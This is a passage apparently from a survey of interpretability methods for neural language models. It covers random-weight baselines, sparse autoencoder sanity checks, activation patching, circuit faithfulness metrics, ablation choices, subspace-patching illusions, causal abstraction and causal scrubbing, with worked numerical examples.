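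Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, tested the role of training by randomising a model's weights. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the number of brain locations tested. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

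The paper's appendix turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B networks with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With B = 20 random networks, as in the paper, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network equals the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network therefore has to beat all twenty for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

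On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The gap between BERT and the random networks widened in the later layers, and a test with twenty random networks can easily miss a real difference, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

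The appendix also reports a test on a small model from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, so the test measured what the later layers add. The last layers clearly beat the random baseline. The figures for the random layers are harder to use, because the text describes a change in R² (the share of variation that the probe accounts for) from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.

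When training has made no difference, the formula limits the chance of a false positive to 5% per test. This is a weaker guarantee than Méloux and colleagues claim when they write that full randomisation of the weights leaves no dead-salmon artefacts by design. A researcher who tests many layers needs a further correction. A significant result supports only the lowest claim on the ladder, that the property can be decoded, and that training made it easier to decode.

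### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model's published weights from before training;
- Gaussian noise in place of every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix;
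- the same kind of noise, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

The study also included a noise control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so a word like "dog" had no consistent representation for the network to use.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen units. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the unit. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored worse than the trained version, and this gap narrowed as the models grew.

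The paper's examples suggest why the scores were so high. In a model with the random weights it had before training, one unit was active on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes or people who train others. A unit in another random version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". But in the trained model, one unit was active on phrases about economic development. Units that respond to a single token are usually easy to describe, so a random network full of them can get a high average score.

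To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is token t's share of the unit's total activation in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A unit that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was mostly lower and did not show the same rise. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the noise control's units had high entropy and no describable pattern. But the largest trained model had some units with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, while in its random versions the scores tended to fall as entropy rose, a difference that was not visible in the average score.

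### What a random network inherits from its input

A random network can contain real structure because random weights do not erase the input. Suppose that an input x is a mixture of a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature is and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions but not the list z, so an SAE trained on Wx may find the same features as one trained on x.

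This equation does not hold exactly for the nonlinear steps in real networks. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with one such step on artificial data made from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions. An SAE could still rebuild the outputs from few active units, but it did almost as well when the inputs were unstructured noise. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. In the noise control, where tokens had no consistent embeddings, interpretability scores fell to about chance, which suggests that the scores, at least, depend on structure inherited from the inputs.

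A high score on a random network is therefore not always an error. The "Stark" unit does respond to "Stark", but it would be a mistake to conclude that training produced it. A feature that only ties with a random network may still be useful. A trained language model has to identify the current word, and it may rely heavily on information that a random network would also have passed on.

### Tests that do separate trained from random models

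Other measures separate trained and random models better. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight tests for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of about 16,000 units on one layer of Pythia-1B, using both untrained and trained versions of the model. They then ran the five tests that made sense for an untrained model.

| Test | What it measures | Model with the higher score |
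|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few units predict a concept, such as a person's profession | Trained |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating units for one concept, such as gender, stops a classifier from confusing it with another | Trained |
| KL divergence score | How well the model's output survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations | Trained |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict when units are active | Trained, slightly |
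| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating units for one class harms only the probe for that class | Random |

The differences on the first two tests were large. Both tests start from a concept that the researchers chose in advance, so a unit does not score high just by being easy to describe. On automated interpretability, the SAEs for both models did far better than a baseline that read the model's raw activations one number at a time. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge pick out whole passages that activate a unit, instead of checking marked tokens, and they suggest this may partly explain why their gap differed from Heap and colleagues' result. This explanation is doubtful, because Heap and colleagues also tried the whole-passage method and again found similar scores for trained and random models.

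A random network can score well even on the concept-based tests. Probes on the full activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. If guessing gives 50%, the random model accounts for 34 of the 44 points above chance. This is because a biography that mentions patients and surgery contains words that indicate the person's profession, and a random network preserves information about those words in its activations. Training accounts for the other 10 points, so a paper that reported only the 94% would make training's contribution look much larger.

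Targeted probe perturbation is the exception to the pattern. The researchers train a probe for each class, such as accountant or dentist, ablate the units most relevant to one class and measure the loss of accuracy:

score = average loss for the matching class − average loss for the other classes

Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing this score between models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not explain why the random model scored higher, since probes that start lower have less accuracy to lose. A fall to 50% is a loss of 34 points from 84% but 44 points from 94%. One possible explanation is that probes on a random model depend on a few words that strongly indicate the class. If each word has its own unit, ablating a few units would remove most of the evidence for one class without affecting the others.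 A trained model might spread the same evidence over many units. Karvonen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is correct, cleanly separated features can come from the text alone.

### Random features in a trained network

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise parts of the SAE. Each SAE unit has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

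- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the decoder and activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The encoder learns, and the decoder vectors can move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting values stays at 0.8 or above.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The table gives results for one common SAE design with about 160 units active at a time, averaged over three training runs.

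| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one unit | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The causal editing test changes SAE units to alter one fact, for example moving Paris to Japan, and checks whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

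According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. An appendix reports 30 comparisons for each measure, across two SAE designs and three layers from two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, some real differences may not have reached significance.

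The soft-frozen decoder also has more room to learn than its name suggests. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a new direction, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen vector has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature, but an SAE may not need such close alignment to score well. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637.

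The frozen decoder is a poor baseline for sparse probing, because the probe uses the units' activations, which come from an encoder that is still trained. The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline, and it scored 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE. Karvonen and colleagues got about 0.65 on the same layer by probing the model's raw activations, so random encoder vectors seem to add nothing there. Sparse probing can therefore detect some learning by the SAE, although the margin is modest.

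The evidence against the other measures is stronger. An SAE confined to the neighbourhood of random directions can reach an explained variance of 0.79 and an interpretability score of 0.88, so neither score establishes that an SAE found the network's own features. Causal editing separated the SAEs on the layer in the table, but on a later layer of the same model every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a good score for a new SAE design would mean little on that layer. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines and report the gap on each measure.

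### Descriptions compared with the text alone

Some tools describe activations in words. A researcher inserts an activation from one language model, the target, into a second model and asks the second model a question about it, such as which country a person comes from. A natural baseline is to give the second model the original text instead of the activation and ask the same question.

Suppose the tool answers 80% of the questions correctly, the text-only baseline 78%, and the second model 30% when given neither the text nor the activation. The tool must be getting information from the activation, because it does much better than 30%. But nearly all of that information could be about the wording of the input, which the researcher already had.

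Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* that a describing model could do well on datasets from earlier work without any access to the target model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the describing model instead of the target model.

There is a mathematical reason why the text is such a strong competitor. The target computes its activations h from the text x, so h cannot contain more information about a property y of the text than x does:

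I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

Here I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. Pimentel and colleagues made this point about probes for grammar. A sufficiently good reader of the text could match any such probe, so a tie with the text-only baseline does not prove that a tool ignores the activations, since it may be recovering the text from them. But if there is a tie, we cannot tell from the questions whether the tool reveals anything about the target beyond its input.

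The same baseline is useful for the deception probes in the previous section. If a model that reads only the transcript detects as many lies as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects the target's intentions.

A better test uses a question that can't be answered from the text alone. Researchers could train the target on an invented fact, for example that a fictional person lives in Oslo, and then collect its activations on a sentence that contains only the person's name. The second model has never seen the fact, so the text-only baseline can do no better than chance. If the tool answers "Oslo" from the target's activations, but not from those of a copy that never learned the fact, the answer came from what the target had learned.

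## What an intervention on a network shows

A tool may be able to read "Oslo" from a network's activations, but the network may not use that information to answer a question. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. How much they can conclude depends on what they changed, what they put in its place and how they measured the result.

### Activation patching step by step

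Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". The method takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output.
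3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the patched run moves the output towards "Paris", the copied activation carries something that helps to produce that answer. A common output measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share of the effect that the patch recovers is

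recovered effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the patch recovers (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%. The result can be below 0% or above 100%. A patched difference of 5 would give 125%, and −1 would give −25%.

The effects of separate patches need not add up, so 75% can't be read as the component's share of the work. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and compared the joint effect with the sum of the layers' individual effects. With groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum. A peak from a five-layer patch is therefore evidence about the five layers together, and the middle layer may have little effect by itself.

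Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. The two directions can give different results. If a behaviour needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it.

### Criteria for a circuit

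A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives without the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out four ways to test a circuit, which correspond to these two properties:

| Input | Intervention | Expected result | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
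| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Ablating everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. After restoration, the clean signal can leave the circuit and reach the output through other components. Ablating those components blocks these routes.

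Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model, complete if removing the same set of heads from both does similar damage, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. If F is again the average logit difference and C is the circuit, minimality requires that for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

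The formal versions of these criteria do not always capture the ideas behind them. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a model in which component A does the whole task, while two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel when the model adds the three outputs. Removing only one of these two changes the sum, so each passes the minimality test, although removing both would change nothing. The circuit of all three components meets every criterion, and so does A alone. Testing the removal of whole groups would expose the useless pair, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to test.

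The criteria also overlap. If K is empty, the completeness test is the same as the faithfulness test, so an unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete, even if it is unfaithful because it contains too much.

### Backup components

The minimality formula includes the set K to account for components that can stand in for each other. Niels and Iván give an example in which a model must perform two subtasks. Component A does one, and either of two heads, B₁ and B₂, can do the other. Normally B₁ is active and suppresses B₂.

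| Components left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B₁ and B₂ | 1 |
| A and B₂ | 1 |
| A and B₁ | 1 |
| A | 0.5 |

Ablating either head alone changes nothing, because B₂ takes over when B₁ is removed and is idle otherwise. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, but the score falls by half when both are removed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* gives a simpler minimality condition, under which removing any single component must worsen the circuit's match with the model. A circuit containing both heads would fail that condition but meets Wang and colleagues' version, because removing B₁ makes a large difference once K contains B₂.

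The circuit of A and B₁ is faithful, with a score of 1, but incomplete. Without B₁ the circuit scores 0.5, while the full model without B₁ still scores 1 because B₂ takes over. On ordinary inputs B₁ is active and B₂ is idle, so an account of normal operation can leave B₂ out, but anyone who wants to remove the behaviour has to disable both B₁ and B₂. A researcher can measure B₁'s direct contribution by ablating it while holding B₂ at its idle value, which lowers the model's score to 0.5.

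Compensation of this kind also occurs outside the name circuit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), several families of models compensate for the loss of single attention heads, but imperfectly and by varying amounts. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does little, and no fixed correction could recover the head's direct contribution from it.

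### Corrupted prompts and output measures

A researcher can corrupt a prompt by swapping its key words, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent them. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which fitted an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its middle layers, but the peak was barely visible with swapped words. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

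Results on the Mary and John task suggest why the methods disagree. On clean sentences, the name movers give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces another valid sentence with "John" as the answer, and the name movers attend to "John" just as they normally attend to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the name movers split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after the name swap. The heads looked about half as important under noise, probably because the noise had also damaged other information that the name movers need. One duplicate-token head appeared to hurt performance under noise, although other evidence indicates that it helps.

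The choice of output measure can also make researchers miss components. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They first measured the probability of the correct name, which after a swap was only 0.03 on average. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and the cut-off was a drop of 0.027. Patching head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022, so the head was not detected. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither negative head. They detected both heads with the logit difference because it has no lower bound.

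The logit difference has its own limitation, because it doesn't detect heads that raise the scores of all names equally. It is useful for studying how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not for studying why the model outputs a name at all.

Patching results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts. Zhang and Nanda found that patching missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed "Mary" and the first "John". Patching traces whatever information differs between the original and corrupted prompts, so a list of "important heads" means little without a description of that difference.

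### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation requires a choice of replacement value. Suppose that a component outputs 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John".

- **Zero ablation** replaces the 11 with 0. This removes the information about the name, but also a constant 10 that later components may rely on.
- **Mean ablation** replaces the 11 with 10, the average over a reference set of inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant.
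- **Resample ablation** replaces the 11 with the value from another input, such as 9. This also keeps the constant, but it introduces information that favours a different answer.

Miller and colleagues use a circuit for recalling whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball to show how the results of mean and resample ablation can differ. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead replaced its activations with those from prompts about players of other sports, accuracy fell to 0%, because the new activations pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer.

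They also repeated the faithfulness test on the name circuit, varying details that many readers would skip over.

| Test of the name circuit | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Original test: mean ablation of heads outside the circuit, at specified word positions | 87% |
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Close to 150% on average |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
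| Ablate at all word positions | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The figure for connections comes from Miller and colleagues' accompanying post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. They averaged activations over different sentences than Wang and colleagues did, so the switch from heads to connections may not explain the whole gap between 87% and 150%. The reduction from resampling was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.

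A score of 150% means that the isolated circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does, so it indicates a worse match than a score of 87%. This is a problem for the original claim because Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads but ablated only whole heads. Their test left in place some connections that their description omits, such as direct connections from the previous-token heads to the name movers.

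The order of averaging and dividing matters because sentences differ in how strongly the full model prefers the right name. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On some real sentences, Miller and colleagues got tens of thousands of percent. They interpret the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Dividing by a full-model difference close to zero can also produce huge percentages, so the outliers alone do not prove this interpretation. De Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, avoided the division by using KL divergence to measure how much the circuit's output probabilities differ from the model's. They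 still found ordinary sentences on which the name circuit failed to behave like the model.

Some of these choices have a right answer. A researcher who describes a circuit by its connections and word positions should ablate at that level. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program calculates the share of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. That connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

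An earlier evaluation compared the results of three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling with the zero-ablation circuit, and none of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues instead used the resampling circuit as the reference and made all three algorithms work on connections. Each then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the earlier errors came from a mismatch between how the algorithms were run and the circuit used to score them.

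One response is to report several measures. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that gives six diagnostics instead of a single faithfulness score. Researchers can then see where the measures disagree, but they still have to decide which one fits the claim.

### Activations outside their normal range

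Zero ablation and added noise can produce activations that a network never computes on real text, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Patching in activations from a prompt with some words swapped reduces this risk, because both prompts are ordinary text. But the patched run still combines activations from two different runs, and that combination may never occur on real text.

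Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching can produce activations outside the set that a class of input normally produces. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. With enough patches, the same thing happens for nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

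Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on real networks: patching along an average difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching learned directions. All three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other doesn't affect it. In general, adding v to the activations h has no effect on a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh.

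An unusual activation is harmful when it switches on a pathway that is idle on ordinary inputs. The output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason, or the network's behaviour may change in a way the experiment does not measure. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim. A shift that leaves the final output unchanged still matters if it alters an intermediate layer that the claim is about.

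Grant and colleagues added a training term that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. They call it an initial step. It reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an activation can look natural overall and still act through an unusual pathway.

### The dispute over subspace patching

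Researchers can patch a single direction in the space of activations and leave the rest alone. If d is a direction of length 1, h the current activation and h′ the activation from the source input, the patched activation is

h + (d·h′ − d·h)d

This gives h the source's value along d. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds d by adjusting a direction until the patched network gives the outputs that a researcher's hypothesis predicts. Because training uses only the outputs, it may find a direction that produces them through a mechanism the researcher didn't expect.

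Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can create an illusion of understanding. A patched direction can have two parts, one that tracks the feature but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but is normally dormant. For example, suppose a network has three units, a, b and c. Units a and c copy the input, b is always 0, and the output is 2b + c. A researcher patches the direction that mixes a and b equally, d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using a source input of 5.

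| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source input of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patched run | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched output is 5, exactly as if the input had changed. Yet c, which carries the input to the output in every ordinary run, is still 1. The patch used the difference in a to push b away from 0. Patching either one alone would not change the output, because the output doesn't depend on a, and b is 0 in both runs.

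Makelov and colleagues concluded that controlling a behaviour through a direction is a separate aim from locating a feature in that direction. They did not reject subspace patching, and explored what further evidence would show that a patched direction is faithful to the model.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to both the definition of an illusion and the evidence that illusions occur in practice. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, including some that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If so, many of those illusions should disappear with better training and evaluation.

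The three-unit network also shows why "dormant pathway" is hard to define. Everything after this layer depends only on the sum 2b + c, which is 5 both in the patched run and in an ordinary run with an input of 5, so the rest of the network computes the same thing in both. To call b a dormant pathway, a researcher has to treat b and c as separate routes. That is reasonable if they are separate neurons or attention heads, but less so if they are just two axes someone chose to describe the same space.

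Makelov and colleagues assume that a good explanation must identify the route the network uses on ordinary inputs, and that researchers can tell this route from a dormant one. Wu and colleagues seem to put more weight on whether an explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions, and do not count it as a fault if the direction includes a part that later layers ignore. Both groups agree that the examples were useful to the field, but they disagree on whether the definition identifies real errors and whether the observed cases reveal a general danger or a flaw in particular experiments.

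Much of the disagreement depends on which claim the intervention is meant to support. The patch in the three-unit network supports the claim that changing the activation along d controls the output, but not the claim that the network normally carries its input along d. Before making the second claim, a researcher can check whether the patch changes anything that stays constant on ordinary inputs, as b does here. Grant and colleagues point out that movement along a dormant direction by definition departs from the natural activations. The check can mislead if the sample of inputs is small, because a pathway the network rarely uses would also look dormant.

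### Relevance and role

Even if a patch keeps activations in their normal range and acts through the normal pathway, its effect shows only that the component is relevant. A component can be essential for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without storing anything about Paris. Zhang and Nanda saw large effects from the earliest MLP layers in their factual recall experiments, but discounted them because GPT-2's first MLP layer strongly influences its output on any task.

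In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to choose between two possible capitals, and selected 12 neurons based on the effect of zero-ablating them. Zero-ablating all 12 reduced the logit difference in favor of the correct answer by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where the drop was 24%. These results might suggest that the neurons hold knowledge of capitals.

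But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The neurons supplied an almost constant signal that the model needed to answer, but showed no sign of carrying the answer itself. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this because it tests only whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

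Yavuz also studied questions with an intermediate step, where the model must get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. Qwen3-1.7B then began its reply with the intermediate answer for 9 of 11 questions, which suggests that the neurons carry that answer. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer, by a median of 85% to 92% across three small models. Part of the effect was therefore general disruption, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

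Researchers can test a hypothesis about a component's role by replacing its activation with values for which the hypothesis predicts different results. Miller and colleagues give an example from causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research. If a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 4 with its activation for 10 should leave the output unchanged, while replacing it with the activation for 7 should make the rest of the network treat the number as odd. A component that responds to the number's size would probably fail the test with 10, even though ablating it might do as much damage as ablating one that detects evenness.

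## Whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

The test with 4, 10 and 7 checks what a single component responds to. An algorithm has several variables and fixed steps between them, so a claim that a network carries it out implies many predictions about the network's components. Researchers usually state these predictions in terms of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables matches some part of the network, and changing a variable affects the algorithm's output the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's output.

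### A worked swap

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher proposes that it first computes the partial sum s = x + y and then adds z. The test uses two inputs:

- On the base input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6.
- On the source input (4, 5, 6), s is 9 and the output is 15.

In the algorithm's base run, replacing s with its source value of 9 and keeping z at 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of the network holds s, copying that part's activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 as well. This swap is an interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that it is sometimes called activation patching. Here, though, the algorithm predicts the exact output.

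A single 12 is weak evidence, because other hypotheses can predict it too:

| What the patched part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), a part that holds y + z also gives 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, including pairs on which rival algorithms disagree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the score over all of them:

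IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps

IIA has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a variable has two values, each value leads to a different answer, and the two inputs have the same value in half of the pairs. A network that solves the task but is unaffected by the swap will still match the algorithm on that half, so an IIA of 50% is no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

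### Searching for the variable

Before testing the part that holds s, a researcher has to find it, and it may not be a set of neurons. If one neuron holds s + q and another holds s − q, where q is some unrelated quantity, neither neuron holds s by itself. But the direction in which both rise together does. The DAS method from the previous section looks for such directions, and it can search for several at once. The researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy, and the search then repeats four steps:

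1. Run the base and source inputs, and rotate both activations to a new set of axes.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's prediction.

The network's own weights never change. If φ is the change of axes, P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, the patched activation is

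φ⁻¹(Pφ(h_s) + (1 − P)φ(h_b))

The function φ, called the alignment map, must be reversible but need not be a rotation. Because the search trains φ on the algorithm's predictions, a high IIA can arise either because φ picks out a variable that the network uses or because φ is flexible enough to construct one itself.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, the method behind the earlier test for even numbers, uses a different kind of swap. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher swaps activations that should be interchangeable under the hypothesis and checks that the network still does its task. If a component holds only x + y, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6, because x + y is 3 in both cases. Any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can take its activation from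 a random input. The researcher makes such swaps throughout the network and measures how much its performance drops. A large drop means that the network uses something the hypothesis left out.

An interchange intervention can test whether different values of s have the predicted effects, while scrubbing tests whether equal values have equal effects. Scrubbing can fail to test a very detailed hypothesis, because more detail permits fewer swaps. For example, the hypothesis that a component holds x, y and z exactly permits swaps only between identical inputs. Those swaps change nothing, so the hypothesis passes whatever the component does. To judge a good score, readers need to know how many swaps the hypothesis allowed.

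### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

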